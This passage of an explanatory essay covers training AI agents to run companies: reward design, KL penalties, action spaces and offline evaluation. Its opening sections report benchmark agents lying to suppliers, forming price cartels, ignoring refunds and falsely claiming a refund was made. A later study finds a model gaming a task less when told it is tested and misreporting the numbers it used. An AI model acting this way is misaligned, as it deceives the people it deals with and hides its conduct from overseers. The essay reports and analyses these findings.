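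Some of them also lie to get it cheaply. The table combines single-player scores with conduct in both versions, as described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
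| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied by this standard in one run. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

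The agents also treated customers badly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6, which held the record in early 2026, told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Opus 5 made no such false promises, but it mostly ignored complaints. Across six Arena games it paid $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one game Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because it found no clear penalty. Magalhães (2026), in *IA caloteira*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 also refused refunds and lied for profit.

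The agents had rivals they could collude with. Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. TechFeed adds that after Opus 5 abandoned its agreement with Kimi K3, it kept quiet for a week, while both competitors undercut the other model. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone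 could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do.

### How much the vending machine proves

The models may have treated the benchmark as a game, in which case their conduct might not carry over to a real business. Fable 5 wrote at one point that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 remembered reading about the benchmark's design and suspected all year that its suppliers and customers were part of a test. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods, but this excessive caution explains only part of its low score.

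TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own evaluations, five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, found a lower rate of deception in Opus 5 than in the company's other recent models. The two findings could both be right, since Anthropic's audits don't put the model in a contest for money. But a company that hires an agent to make money puts it in a situation much closer to the contest. Nobody has established that a model can reliably tell simulated customers from real ones, so the fact that the Arena was a simulation is weak assurance that real customers would be treated better.

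Misconduct didn't reliably produce high scores. GPT-6 Astra never lied and finished near the top. Fable 5 colluded but lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

For training, though, how a model's attempts compare with each other mostly matters more than how they compare with another model's. In the attempt where Opus 5.5 invented a price, it got cheaper soda than it would have by telling the truth. If the final balance were the reward, training would tend to make that lie more likely. Andon Labs tests finished models and doesn't train them on the score, so its results show how agents respond to an instruction to make money. An agent trained on the same score for thousands of simulated years could well behave worse.

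### Why not just tell it?

A language model can read, so maybe the builder should replace the numerical reward with a written instruction such as "run the firm honestly and for the long term". This is a better idea than it would have been with older agents. The owners wouldn't have to list every kind of damage the agent should avoid. Opus 5.5 refused to collude about thirty times under an instruction that mentioned only money, so a model can evidently behave quite decently even under a bad instruction, and a better one should help.

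The owners don't need a score if the model already runs companies well. But if they want it to improve through practice, they need some way to judge which attempts were better, which amounts to scoring them.

A second language model could produce the score by reading the record of each attempt and grading it against the written instruction. Xiaomi does this for some office tasks. This method is practical to run thousands of times, and it can penalise a fake quote that never appears in the accounts. But the second model reads only the record, so an agent that makes up a price will lose marks if it admits this in a note but not if it keeps quiet.

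Some evidence suggests that models already adjust to what they think a grader is looking for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 appeared honest until peralice looked closely and found that the numbers it claimed to use differed from the ones in its code. A judge that relied on the agent's own account would have given those attempts good marks. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

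A board could do the scoring. Directors can ask questions and notice when something seems wrong, but they can't grade the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps. In practice they would grade a few hundred, and the builder would train a judge model to imitate them. The builder could also score the agent from the company's accounts, which are plentiful and hard to dispute, but this brings back the problems with time horizons and unmeasured work. A sensible builder would probably use all of these methods and check them against one another, and the agent would then learn whatever satisfies the combination.

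### Staying close to a model people trust

If no reward is quite right, the builder can limit how far the agent goes in pursuing it. The common method starts with a base model whose behaviour people find acceptable, and charges the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

E[*r*(*x*)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for behaviour *x*, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how improbable the agent's behaviour would be coming from the base model, relative to how often the agent does it. The weight β sets the size of the charge. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy under this rule takes the base model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(*r*(*x*)/β), then rescales them to add up to 1.

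Suppose the base model writes an honest email to a supplier 99% of the time and a dishonest one 1% of the time, with β = 1. If the dishonest email earns 3 more units of reward, its share rises to about 17%. If it earns 10 more, its share rises to over 99%. The penalty limits the effect of a small error in the reward, but a large enough error overwhelms it unless the base model gives the rewarded behaviour zero probability.

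Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, found a deeper problem, which is that builders have only a model that predicts what the trusted person would do, not the person's actual policy. When a good predictor is uncertain, it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the booking firm's founder would never bribe an official. The founder's actual policy gives a bribe zero probability, so the penalty for one would be infinite. But a predictor trained on nine years of the founder's emails, none of which involve applying for a foreign licence, might give a bribe in that situation a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for an agent that is certain to bribe is then ln(1,000), or about 6.9. An agent that drifts from the base model by a harmless-looking 0.01 on each of a thousand routine decisions accumulates a penalty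 of 10, so a total limit loose enough to allow ordinary learning would also allow the bribe.

Improving the predictor's reasoning under uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty, because it should be unsure in a truly new situation. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, using algorithmic information theory, which measures a pattern's complexity by the length of its shortest description. They say that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. The penalty is still useful in situations that resemble the founder's past ones, because there the predictor has good grounds for confidence and bad behaviour still incurs a large penalty.

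Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Doubt about whether the founder would approve then counts against an action, whereas the usual penalty lets the agent exploit that doubt. The agent would refuse the bribe, but it would also hesitate over the foreign licence, the first acquisition and any price the founder never tried. The proposal is theoretical, and a firm that adopted it would need someone available to decide unfamiliar cases, which are a large part of a chief executive's job.

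## Deciding which actions the agent can take

On each turn in Go, a player can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass, so DeepMind could give AlphaGo Zero a complete list of actions. Nobody can write such a list for the booking firm. It can sign a contract with any combination of clauses, reorganise its support team, start selling shampoo, or write to a salon that is about to leave. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token email has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, nearly all of them gibberish.

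Many of a manager's actions are instructions that other people have to interpret. If the founder tells the support staff to be more generous with refunds, one employee may refund a month's fee after any complaint, while another refunds only the salons that threaten to cancel. The same instruction could have a different effect next year, after half the team has left.

The most valuable action may be one the builder never thought of. Suppose each of the firm's 2,000 salons takes $10,000 a month in bookings. If the firm handled those payments for a 1% fee, it would bring in $200,000 a month before costs, compared with $80,000 from subscriptions. A builder who let the agent control only prices, advertising and staffing would have ruled out payment handling without noticing.

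### Ratios, tools or plain language

Suppose a rival's software fails for three days and its customers start looking for a replacement. How the agent can respond depends on its action space, the set of actions it can choose from.

In the narrowest design, the agent sets a few financial ratios each quarter, such as debt or investment as a share of the firm's assets. *AlphaManager*, which learns from company accounts, uses nine such decisions. This kind of agent can raise investment but can't specify what the money is for. Exploration is relatively easy because there are few settings and similar settings usually have similar effects.

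Mistakes are hard to notice, though, because any number within the range is a valid action. A bad choice shows up only as disappointing accounts several quarters later. An agent that learns from old records may also overestimate the value of ratios that no company tried, because it extrapolates without evidence (*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, 2026). The agent also can't set every ratio independently. If the firm borrows $100,000, spends $60,000 on software and changes nothing else, its cash rises by $40,000, whatever level of cash the agent chose. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2026) handles such restrictions by letting the set of feasible actions depend on the current state.

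A broader design gives the agent a fixed set of business tools that take arguments, such as one that sets the price of a given plan. CEO-Bench has 34 tools. The agent could use them to advertise to the rival's customers on the day of the failure, but it couldn't offer to transfer their appointments for free unless someone had built a tool for that. Exploration is harder, because the effect of one tool often depends on how the agent uses the others. A malformed call fails at once with an error message, and the agent can usually correct it, but a valid call that wastes money looks the same as one that doesn't. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested produced valid calls, yet three of the weaker ones put a smaller share of their advertising money into the best channel than the 20% expected from guessing.

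In the broadest design, the agent writes whatever text and code it likes. It could email the rival's customers that afternoon and write a program to transfer their appointments. Agents in Vending-Bench have similar freedom, so they could start a wholesale business or lie to a supplier. Random exploration is hopeless here, so the design depends on a model that already writes sensible proposals. The model's errors can look like good work. A polite email may promise something the firm can't deliver, and the firm may find out only when a salon asks for it.

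Builders often combine these designs. Agents in CEO-Bench call its tools from programs they write, so one program can apply a discount rule to thousands of customers.

### Negotiating with pairs of numbers

The Supply Chain Management League (SCML) is a competition in which each team's agent runs a factory in a simulated market. The agent negotiates with its suppliers and customers at the same time. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) explains that contracts specify a price and quantity, factories pay penalties for breaking contracts, and agents compete for the highest total profit.

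SCML's *Developing an agent using RL (new in 2024)* explains the interface for reinforcement learning that the organisers have supplied since 2024. One component chooses what the agent observes, another calculates its reward, and a third, the action manager, turns the agent's output into offers.

That output contains a quantity and a price for each trading partner. In SCML's code, the agent ends a negotiation by setting the quantity to zero. It accepts the partner's latest offer by repeating the same quantity and price, and any other pair rejects that offer and proposes a new one. If a supplier offers four units at the low price, the agent can reply with "four, low" to accept, "six, low" to ask for more units, or zero to end the negotiation.

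By default, the interface supports up to 16 partners, quantities from 0 to 10 and, according to SCML's documentation, two price levels. That gives 22 possible quantity-price pairs for each partner and 22¹⁶, or about 3 × 10²¹, joint actions at every step.

Markets vary in size, so the action manager sometimes changes the agent's actions. If there are more partners than the agent can handle, it ends negotiations with the extra ones. If there are fewer, it moves the leftover quantities to the existing partners. In the documentation's example, an agent expects four partners and chooses quantities of 2, 3, 2 and 1, but the market has only two. The 3 matches the second partner's offer, so it becomes an acceptance. The action manager adds the 3 leftover units to the first partner's 2, making a counter-offer for 5. This is sensible if the agent wanted eight units in total, but not if it was ordering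 little from the first partner because that supplier had proved unreliable.

The agent can't explain why it needs a lower price, promise to return next month, or make one deal conditional on another. Its only reward is the change in its balance at the end of each simulated day, so it has to work out which of its many offers helped. The organisers doubt that a single policy would work in every market. They suggest training separate models for different kinds of market, with a fallback agent for any other kind.

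Hand-written rules have done well in this competition. In 2025, for the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied on rules specific to the game. The winner of the harder track set minimum prices based on expected manufacturing and storage costs. These results don't prove that learning is worse, since the teams differed in skill and effort. The organisers also note that some of the best earlier agents used reinforcement learning. An agent that used it tied for first place in a related negotiation league in 2025. Its learned component controlled only how quickly it conceded, which probably helped because that is a much smaller choice than one among 3 × 10²¹ joint actions.

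### Counting the choices

When an action has several parts, the number of possible actions is the product of the number of choices for each part. An agent that sets nine ratios each quarter, with ten levels for each, has 10⁹ possible actions. Trying each one once would take about 190 times as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in all its training.

Agents in CEO-Bench can set advertising spending separately for each combination of channel and customer group. With five channels and 26 groups, they have 130 amounts to set. If each amount had ten possible levels, there would be 10¹³⁰ possible combinations each week, not counting prices.

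The standard theory of how much experience this requires starts with the tabular case, where the agent learns about every combination of state and action separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can find a policy within ε of the best, with high probability, after about

*SAH*³/ε² episodes

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions and *H* is the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that no method can do better in the worst case, so ten times as many actions can require ten times as much experience.

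The tabular case needs so many episodes because the agent learns nothing about charging $41 from charging $40. In practice, the results of different actions are usually related. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) covers the case where rewards and changes of state depend linearly on *d* known features, such as the price and the size of the advertising budget. About *d*³*H*⁴/ε² episodes are then enough, however many actions there are.

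Suppose the booking firm has only 100 possible states and makes one decision a month, and each episode is one year of trading. The maximum return is 12, and the firm will accept a policy whose return is within 1.2 of the best policy's.

| Possible actions | Episodes, tabular case | Episodes, 20 linear features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 115 million |
| 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 115 million |
| 10¹³⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹³⁵ | 115 million |

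These figures leave out constants, so they show only how the requirements grow. With ten actions, the linear guarantee is worse than the tabular one, but with 10⁹ actions it is better by a factor of about a million. The linear guarantee holds only if the features determine what happens, and Steier warns that applying it to arbitrary neural-network features can give misleading confidence. The firm would still need a simulator to get 115 million years of experience.

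### When the parts of a decision interact

The agent can also choose each part of an action separately. It can score ten levels for each of the 130 advertising amounts, or 1,300 options in all, rather than 10¹³⁰ complete plans, and then pick the best level for each amount. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method, called action branching, to adjust several settings of a search algorithm at once.

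Choosing each part independently can lead to bad decisions when the parts interact. Suppose extra advertising alone would lose the booking firm $50,000, because the new salons would get poor support and leave. Extra support staff alone would lose $20,000, but both together would earn $100,000. An agent that starts with neither and tests one change at a time will conclude that each is a mistake.

*SAINT* (2025) tested this problem in a simulated maze where each action combines many small movements. Methods that chose the movements independently or one after another got worse or stopped improving as the number of movements grew. A network that accounted for the other movements when choosing each one earned the highest reward at every number tested. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used causal statistics to work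 out when an agent can estimate the value of each part of an action separately without bias. The resulting method learned from less data in several control tasks and in a set of sepsis treatment records.

The agent could also learn what each option is worth and leave the calculation to a conventional optimiser. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025) builds an optimiser into the policy for problems such as routing and scheduling. In the booking firm, the agent could estimate what advertising is worth for each channel and customer group, and the optimiser would divide the budget.

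### Decisions that last for months

The booking firm's agent can start a price trial with one decision instead of deciding every morning whether to continue it. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which are actions that can last for many steps. An option consists of a policy to follow, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. A "price trial" option could offer $45 to new salons and stop after 60 days, or earlier if cancellations doubled. The agent could start it only when no other trial was running.

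Over 720 days, an agent that always chooses 60-day options makes 12 decisions instead of 720. By the tabular formula, it needs one-sixtieth as many episodes to reach the same percentage accuracy, other things being equal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains that options can also help with credit assignment, because there are fewer decisions to consider, and with exploration, because the agent commits to one course of action for long enough to learn something. An agent that picked a random price every day would mostly learn how salons react to random prices.

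But the best policy may not be among the options. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a door that sticks. A rigid 60-day price trial would continue even if the firm's main rival went bankrupt on day five. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when another becomes more valuable. If the builder can't supply useful options, finding them can take more experience and computation than solving the original problem directly.

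Managers often delegate tasks and leave the details to someone else. *AOrchestra* (2026) makes delegation an explicit action for language models. The main agent can act directly, delegate a task to a sub-agent or finish, and its objective penalizes the cost of the work. For each sub-agent it creates, the main agent chooses the instructions, context, tools and underlying model.

Training can then focus on the main agent, which delegates tasks to sub-agents. *E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the sub-agents fixed and treats them as part of the environment. It rewards the main agent for good results, low costs and plans that the sub-agents can carry out. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) limits the main agent to a closed list of task types and trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. Employees are harder to treat as a fixed part of the environment, because they change their behaviour as they learn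 what the boss rewards.

According to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the Chinese developer Moonshot reports that its language model Kimi K2.6 can coordinate 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. But Zhang, who surveyed work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trains an agent to decide when to stop, and only one that estimates how changing a particular message would have changed the result.

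*COLLATOR* (2026) estimates the effect of a delegation choice by rerunning the task with only that choice changed. The method raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points on three tests and reduced the sub-agents' token use by 10% to 32%. The booking firm could rerun a task this way only in a simulator.

### Has language solved the problem?

A language model seems to remove the need for a list of actions. When the rival's software fails, the model can suggest several reasonable responses that the builder never programmed. The 10⁵⁰⁰ possible emails hardly matter if the model gives almost all its probability to ones that make sense. A language model also brings some relevant knowledge to almost any business task, whereas earlier agents needed preparation designed for each job. For example, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and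 colleagues (2020) first trained a trading agent on invented market data so that it would spend less time exploring when negotiating.

Developers can also train a model on open-ended proposals if a program can score the results. In *AlphaPilot* (2026), a language model writes a collection of formulas for selecting investments. A program runs each formula on market data and returns detailed feedback, which the model uses to revise the collection over several turns. The reward depends on how useful the final collection is in a later period.

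The booking firm has no program that can score a business plan in this way. Suppose the model generates two plans, a referral scheme and a longer free trial, and one would earn $2,000 a month more than the other. The firm's monthly profit also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The firm would have to try each plan for about 390 months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing only these two actions would therefore take about 65 years in total.

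The firm could do much better by offering the referral scheme to half its salons and the longer trial to the rest, because a bad month for the whole industry would affect both groups. But it can't test a merger or a reorganisation on half of itself. For decisions like these, the model has to rely mostly on what it learned in training about other companies, which may be good enough when the firm's situation is ordinary.

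The model's existing knowledge also limits what it tries. If the idea of handling salons' payments has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a plan, a group of sixteen attempts will almost never include it. Training would then make the model better at choosing among familiar ideas, but the model would not discover the $200,000 a month.

### Spending limits and legal authority

A firm may not want its agent to do everything it can think of, so the board has to limit what the agent may do alone. One way is to restrict the states in which an option can start. For example, the agent could sign supplier contracts only while the firm has enough cash for six months' wages, and only for commitments below $5,000.

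The limit should apply to the total the firm commits to pay, because a three-year software licence at $400 a month costs $14,400 even though each payment is small. There should also be a monthly limit, or the agent could split a $20,000 purchase into five orders. *Reinforcement Learning and Automated Negotiation. A match made in gymnasium* (2024), which introduces SCML's learning interface, lists avoiding bankruptcy among the constraints that an agent must never violate. Spending limits can't guarantee this, because a firm can still go bankrupt through many small orders if its sales collapse.

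How the builder enforces a limit matters as much as its size. If the limit is only a written instruction, the agent may ignore it. If the builder enforces it with a penalty in the reward, the agent may learn to exceed the limit when the gain outweighs the penalty. A block in the payment system works regardless of what the agent writes, as long as the agent can't change the system.

But a payment block doesn't stop the agent from making promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The booking firm could face a similar claim if its agent promised a salon a year of free service. The firm could require a person to approve every contract and unusual offer, but the agent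 would then respond more slowly to opportunities such as the rival's failure.

Approval rules also affect what the agent learns. If it needs approval for purchases over $5,000 and asking doesn't lower its reward, it may ask about everything. If approval takes a week and the delay lowers its reward, it may learn to prefer purchases of $4,900. An agent that has always worked under this limit also has no practice at buying a company. If the board raises the limit to $500,000 after a good year, it will be relying on the agent's record with quite different decisions.

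## Learning from case studies and company records

Business schools teach management largely through case studies. Each one describes a company with a problem, and the class argues about what its manager should do. An agent could read far more cases than any student, and it could also study companies' records of their own decisions. This is offline learning, because the agent sees the results of other people's choices but can't try its own.

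### What a case leaves out

The Case Centre's *Case collection* includes more than 7,500 Harvard Business School cases, and HEC Montréal offers over 1,800 teaching documents in French and English. Harvard's publisher says its cases make up 80% of those that schools use, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Working Capital Review. If each Harvard case counted as one attempt at running a company, all of them together would supply less than a third of the attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

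Many of the popular cases are old. According to the business-school news site Poets&Quants, 22 of the 50 best sellers came out between 1994 and 2003, and only one came out between 2014 and 2023. Four of the 50 are about the clothing chain Zara.

Suppose a professor writes a case about the booking firm's price increase from $40 to $50. The professor picks that month because something interesting happened, and ignores dozens of months in which the founder left the price alone. The professor also knows that salons later left, so the case probably dwells on early complaints that a busy founder could easily have missed. The case describes one action and one result. It may mention options the founder rejected, but it can't include what they would have led to, and it rarely includes how likely the founder was to choose them. The standard statistical method for learning from past decisions requires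 those probabilities.

### Eighty successes and twenty failures

Suppose 1,000 firms bet everything on a new product and 100 of them succeed. Professors publish cases about 80 of the successes and 20 of the failures. Anyone who counts the cases will conclude that the bet works 80% of the time, although it works only 10% of the time. If a success earns $5 million and a failure loses $1 million, the bet loses $400,000 on average, but the average across the published cases is a gain of $3.8 million.

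Someone who knows the full numbers can correct for this by counting each published success as 1.25 firms and each published failure as 45, which restores the 10%. But you can't tell from the cases how many firms failed without anyone writing about them.

Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, made this problem a theme of his teaching. Krakovsky (2004) reports that he got the idea at a seminar where the speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting after early failures and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need those qualities to fail spectacularly. Risky strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results. Firms with very bad results close or change course, so risk goes with success in a study of the survivors.

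Denrell also noticed that people describe the same behaviour as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. This is a particular problem for a language model, which learns from those descriptions. Reweighting the cases wouldn't fix it, because the outcome has already influenced how people described the decisions.

A company's own records are better in this respect because they include dull months and failed projects, but a collection of many companies' records can still leave out the firms that went bankrupt.

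### Judging a new policy by old decisions

If the builder has complete records, the usual way to estimate how well a new policy would have done is importance sampling, which gives more weight to histories that the new policy would have made more likely.

A company's history alternates between the manager's choices and the market's responses. Its probability is therefore the product of the probabilities of all those choices and responses. The market responds to a $50 price in the same way whoever set it, so the responses cancel when the builder divides the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Only the choices remain:

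ρ = [π_new(*a*₁|*s*₁) / π_old(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × … × [π_new(*a*_H|*s*_H) / π_old(*a*_H|*s*_H)]

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that a policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and *H* is the number of decisions. If the builder multiplies each recorded return by its ρ and takes the average, the result is correct in expectation. For example, if the founder raised the price in one of five similar months and the new policy would always raise it, the months with a rise get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0.

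The method requires the old probabilities, which the builder may have to estimate from the records. It also requires the founder to have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. If the founder never raised the price, the records contain no price increases to reweight.

Long histories are a much bigger problem. Suppose managers make one important choice per quarter for five years, with a 50% chance of agreeing with the new policy at each of the 20 choices. The chance that a record matches the new policy throughout is 0.5²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Records from 20,000 firms would contain about 0.02 matches on average, so there is a 98% chance that no firm matches and the estimate is zero. If one firm does match, its large weight makes the estimate about 52 times that firm's return. The estimate is right on average over many such collections of records, but the builder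 has only one. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of decisions.

Some versions of the estimate reduce this problem. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a step-by-step version that weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. About 625 of the 20,000 firms match for the first five quarters, so the estimate for the early rewards is usable. Another version divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate within a plausible range but introduces some bias. If only one firm matches, the estimate is that firm's result.

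The same problem arises in hospitals, which keep far better records than most companies. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An algorithm chose among 25 combinations of treatments every four hours, up to about 20 times per patient. The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the range of possible values. The problem can occur with as few as two decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used records of 44,894 stroke patients, with two decision points and six treatments. After importance weighting, the records carried about as much information as those of 94 patients.

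Matching is even harder with a language-model agent, because no email from the founder will match the agent's word for word. The builder has to sort emails into categories such as "offered a discount", and a 5% discount then counts as the same decision as a 50% discount.

### Filling the gaps with a model

The builder could instead use the records to fit a model of how the firm and its market respond to decisions, then run the new policy in the model. This model-based estimate uses every record, including those that don't match the new policy's decisions, and varies much less from one dataset to another. It assumes the model is accurate for the decisions the new policy would make. If the model isn't, the estimate can be biased, and Jiang and Li point out that there is generally no way to measure this bias from the data.

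Gottesman and colleagues found such an estimate far too optimistic. They scored a patient's survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount for time. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. In the real data, 21% of patients died, but a value of 70 would have required every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

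A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct its errors. For a single decision, it is

*V̂*(*s*) + ρ(*r* − *R̂*(*s*, *a*))

where *V̂*(*s*) is the model's prediction for the new policy, *r* is the actual reward and *R̂*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the model predicted for the recorded action. Suppose the model predicts a profit of $30,000 in a month with a price rise, but such months really earn $34,000. The founder raises the price with a probability of one in five, and the new policy would always raise it. A month without a rise contributes the model's $30,000. A month with one contributes $30,000 + 5 × $4,000 = $50,000.

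| Price rises in five months | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| 2 | $68,000 | $38,000 |

Both methods are right on average, but the doubly robust estimate depends much less on how many rises happen to be in the records. It is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the model or the estimate of the founder's probabilities is correct.

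For a series of decisions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step. A good model then reduces the variance, but the weights still multiply any randomness in the market. For long horizons, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the long product ρ with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. The bias falls if either that ratio or the estimated value function is accurate. The booking firm would have to estimate both from the same limited records.

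All of these methods also depend on how the builder summarises a company's history. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. A builder who sorts the booking firm's months into types could likewise get a different strategy from each sorting.

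### Enough data of the right kind

Theorists measure how well records cover a new policy's decisions with the concentrability coefficient, *C*. For each combination of situation and action, they divide how often it would occur under the policy by how often it appears in the data. *C* is the largest of these ratios. If a policy would set a price above $50 in 10% of months, but only 0.1% of the recorded months have such a price, *C* is at least 100. When *C* is close to 1, the data closely resemble what would happen under the policy.

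A small *C* makes learning feasible when there are few enough situations to track separately. A company faces far too many, so the agent has to generalise using a formula, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. In ordinary prediction, it is enough that the data cover the relevant cases and that the right formula is among the candidates (realizability). These two conditions are not always enough for learning a long series of decisions.

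Good features and broad data may not be enough to estimate a policy's value from company records when the policy involves a long series of decisions. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that any method needs on the order of (*d*/2)ᴴ records in the worst case to make this estimate with useful accuracy, where *d* is the number of features and *H* is the number of successive decisions. This holds even if the value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of the known features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. With 20 features and 12 monthly decisions, that is 10¹², or a trillion, records. With only one decision, ordinary regression would work well.

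The difference comes from how errors accumulate. To value a decision in January, the agent adds January's reward to its estimate for the situation in February, which depends on its estimate for March, and so on. If the new policy leads to situations unlike those in the data, each step back can multiply the error. A $100 error in the December estimate that doubles with each month back becomes $204,800 in the January estimate.

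That result measures coverage by features, which is a weaker condition than a small *C*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) showed that a small *C* isn't enough either. In its example, the agent has two actions, *C* is at most 16, and the agent has to choose between two candidate value functions, one of which is right. The number of records it needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible states. With 10³⁰ states, that is about 10¹⁰ records, ignoring constants.

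Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give some intuition for this. When there are very many possible situations, almost every one in the records appears only once. If the candidate formulas give two situations the same value, the agent can't tell whether they lead to the same future, so it has to treat them as one. Two salon-software firms might both look worth $2 million, even if only one would survive a price war.

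Foster and colleagues' simplest example seems unfair because it includes data about situations that no policy could reach, but they proved a similar result for data produced by real policies. In that case, the number of records the agent needs grows either with the number of states or exponentially with *C* or the effective horizon. Jia and colleagues allowed complete histories from a single behaviour policy, which is what the founder's records would be. Estimating another policy's value can still require a number of histories that grows exponentially with the horizon.

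These theorems show that varied records and a flexible enough network don't guarantee success, but they describe the worst case, and the booking firm's problem may be easier. The problem becomes manageable if the new policy stays close to the old one, or if the candidate formulas satisfy a stricter condition called completeness. Completeness means that if the agent uses any candidate to value next month and works back to this month, the result is also a candidate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) warns that a richer set of candidates can violate this condition more severely, so a larger network may not help.

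### What the founder knew

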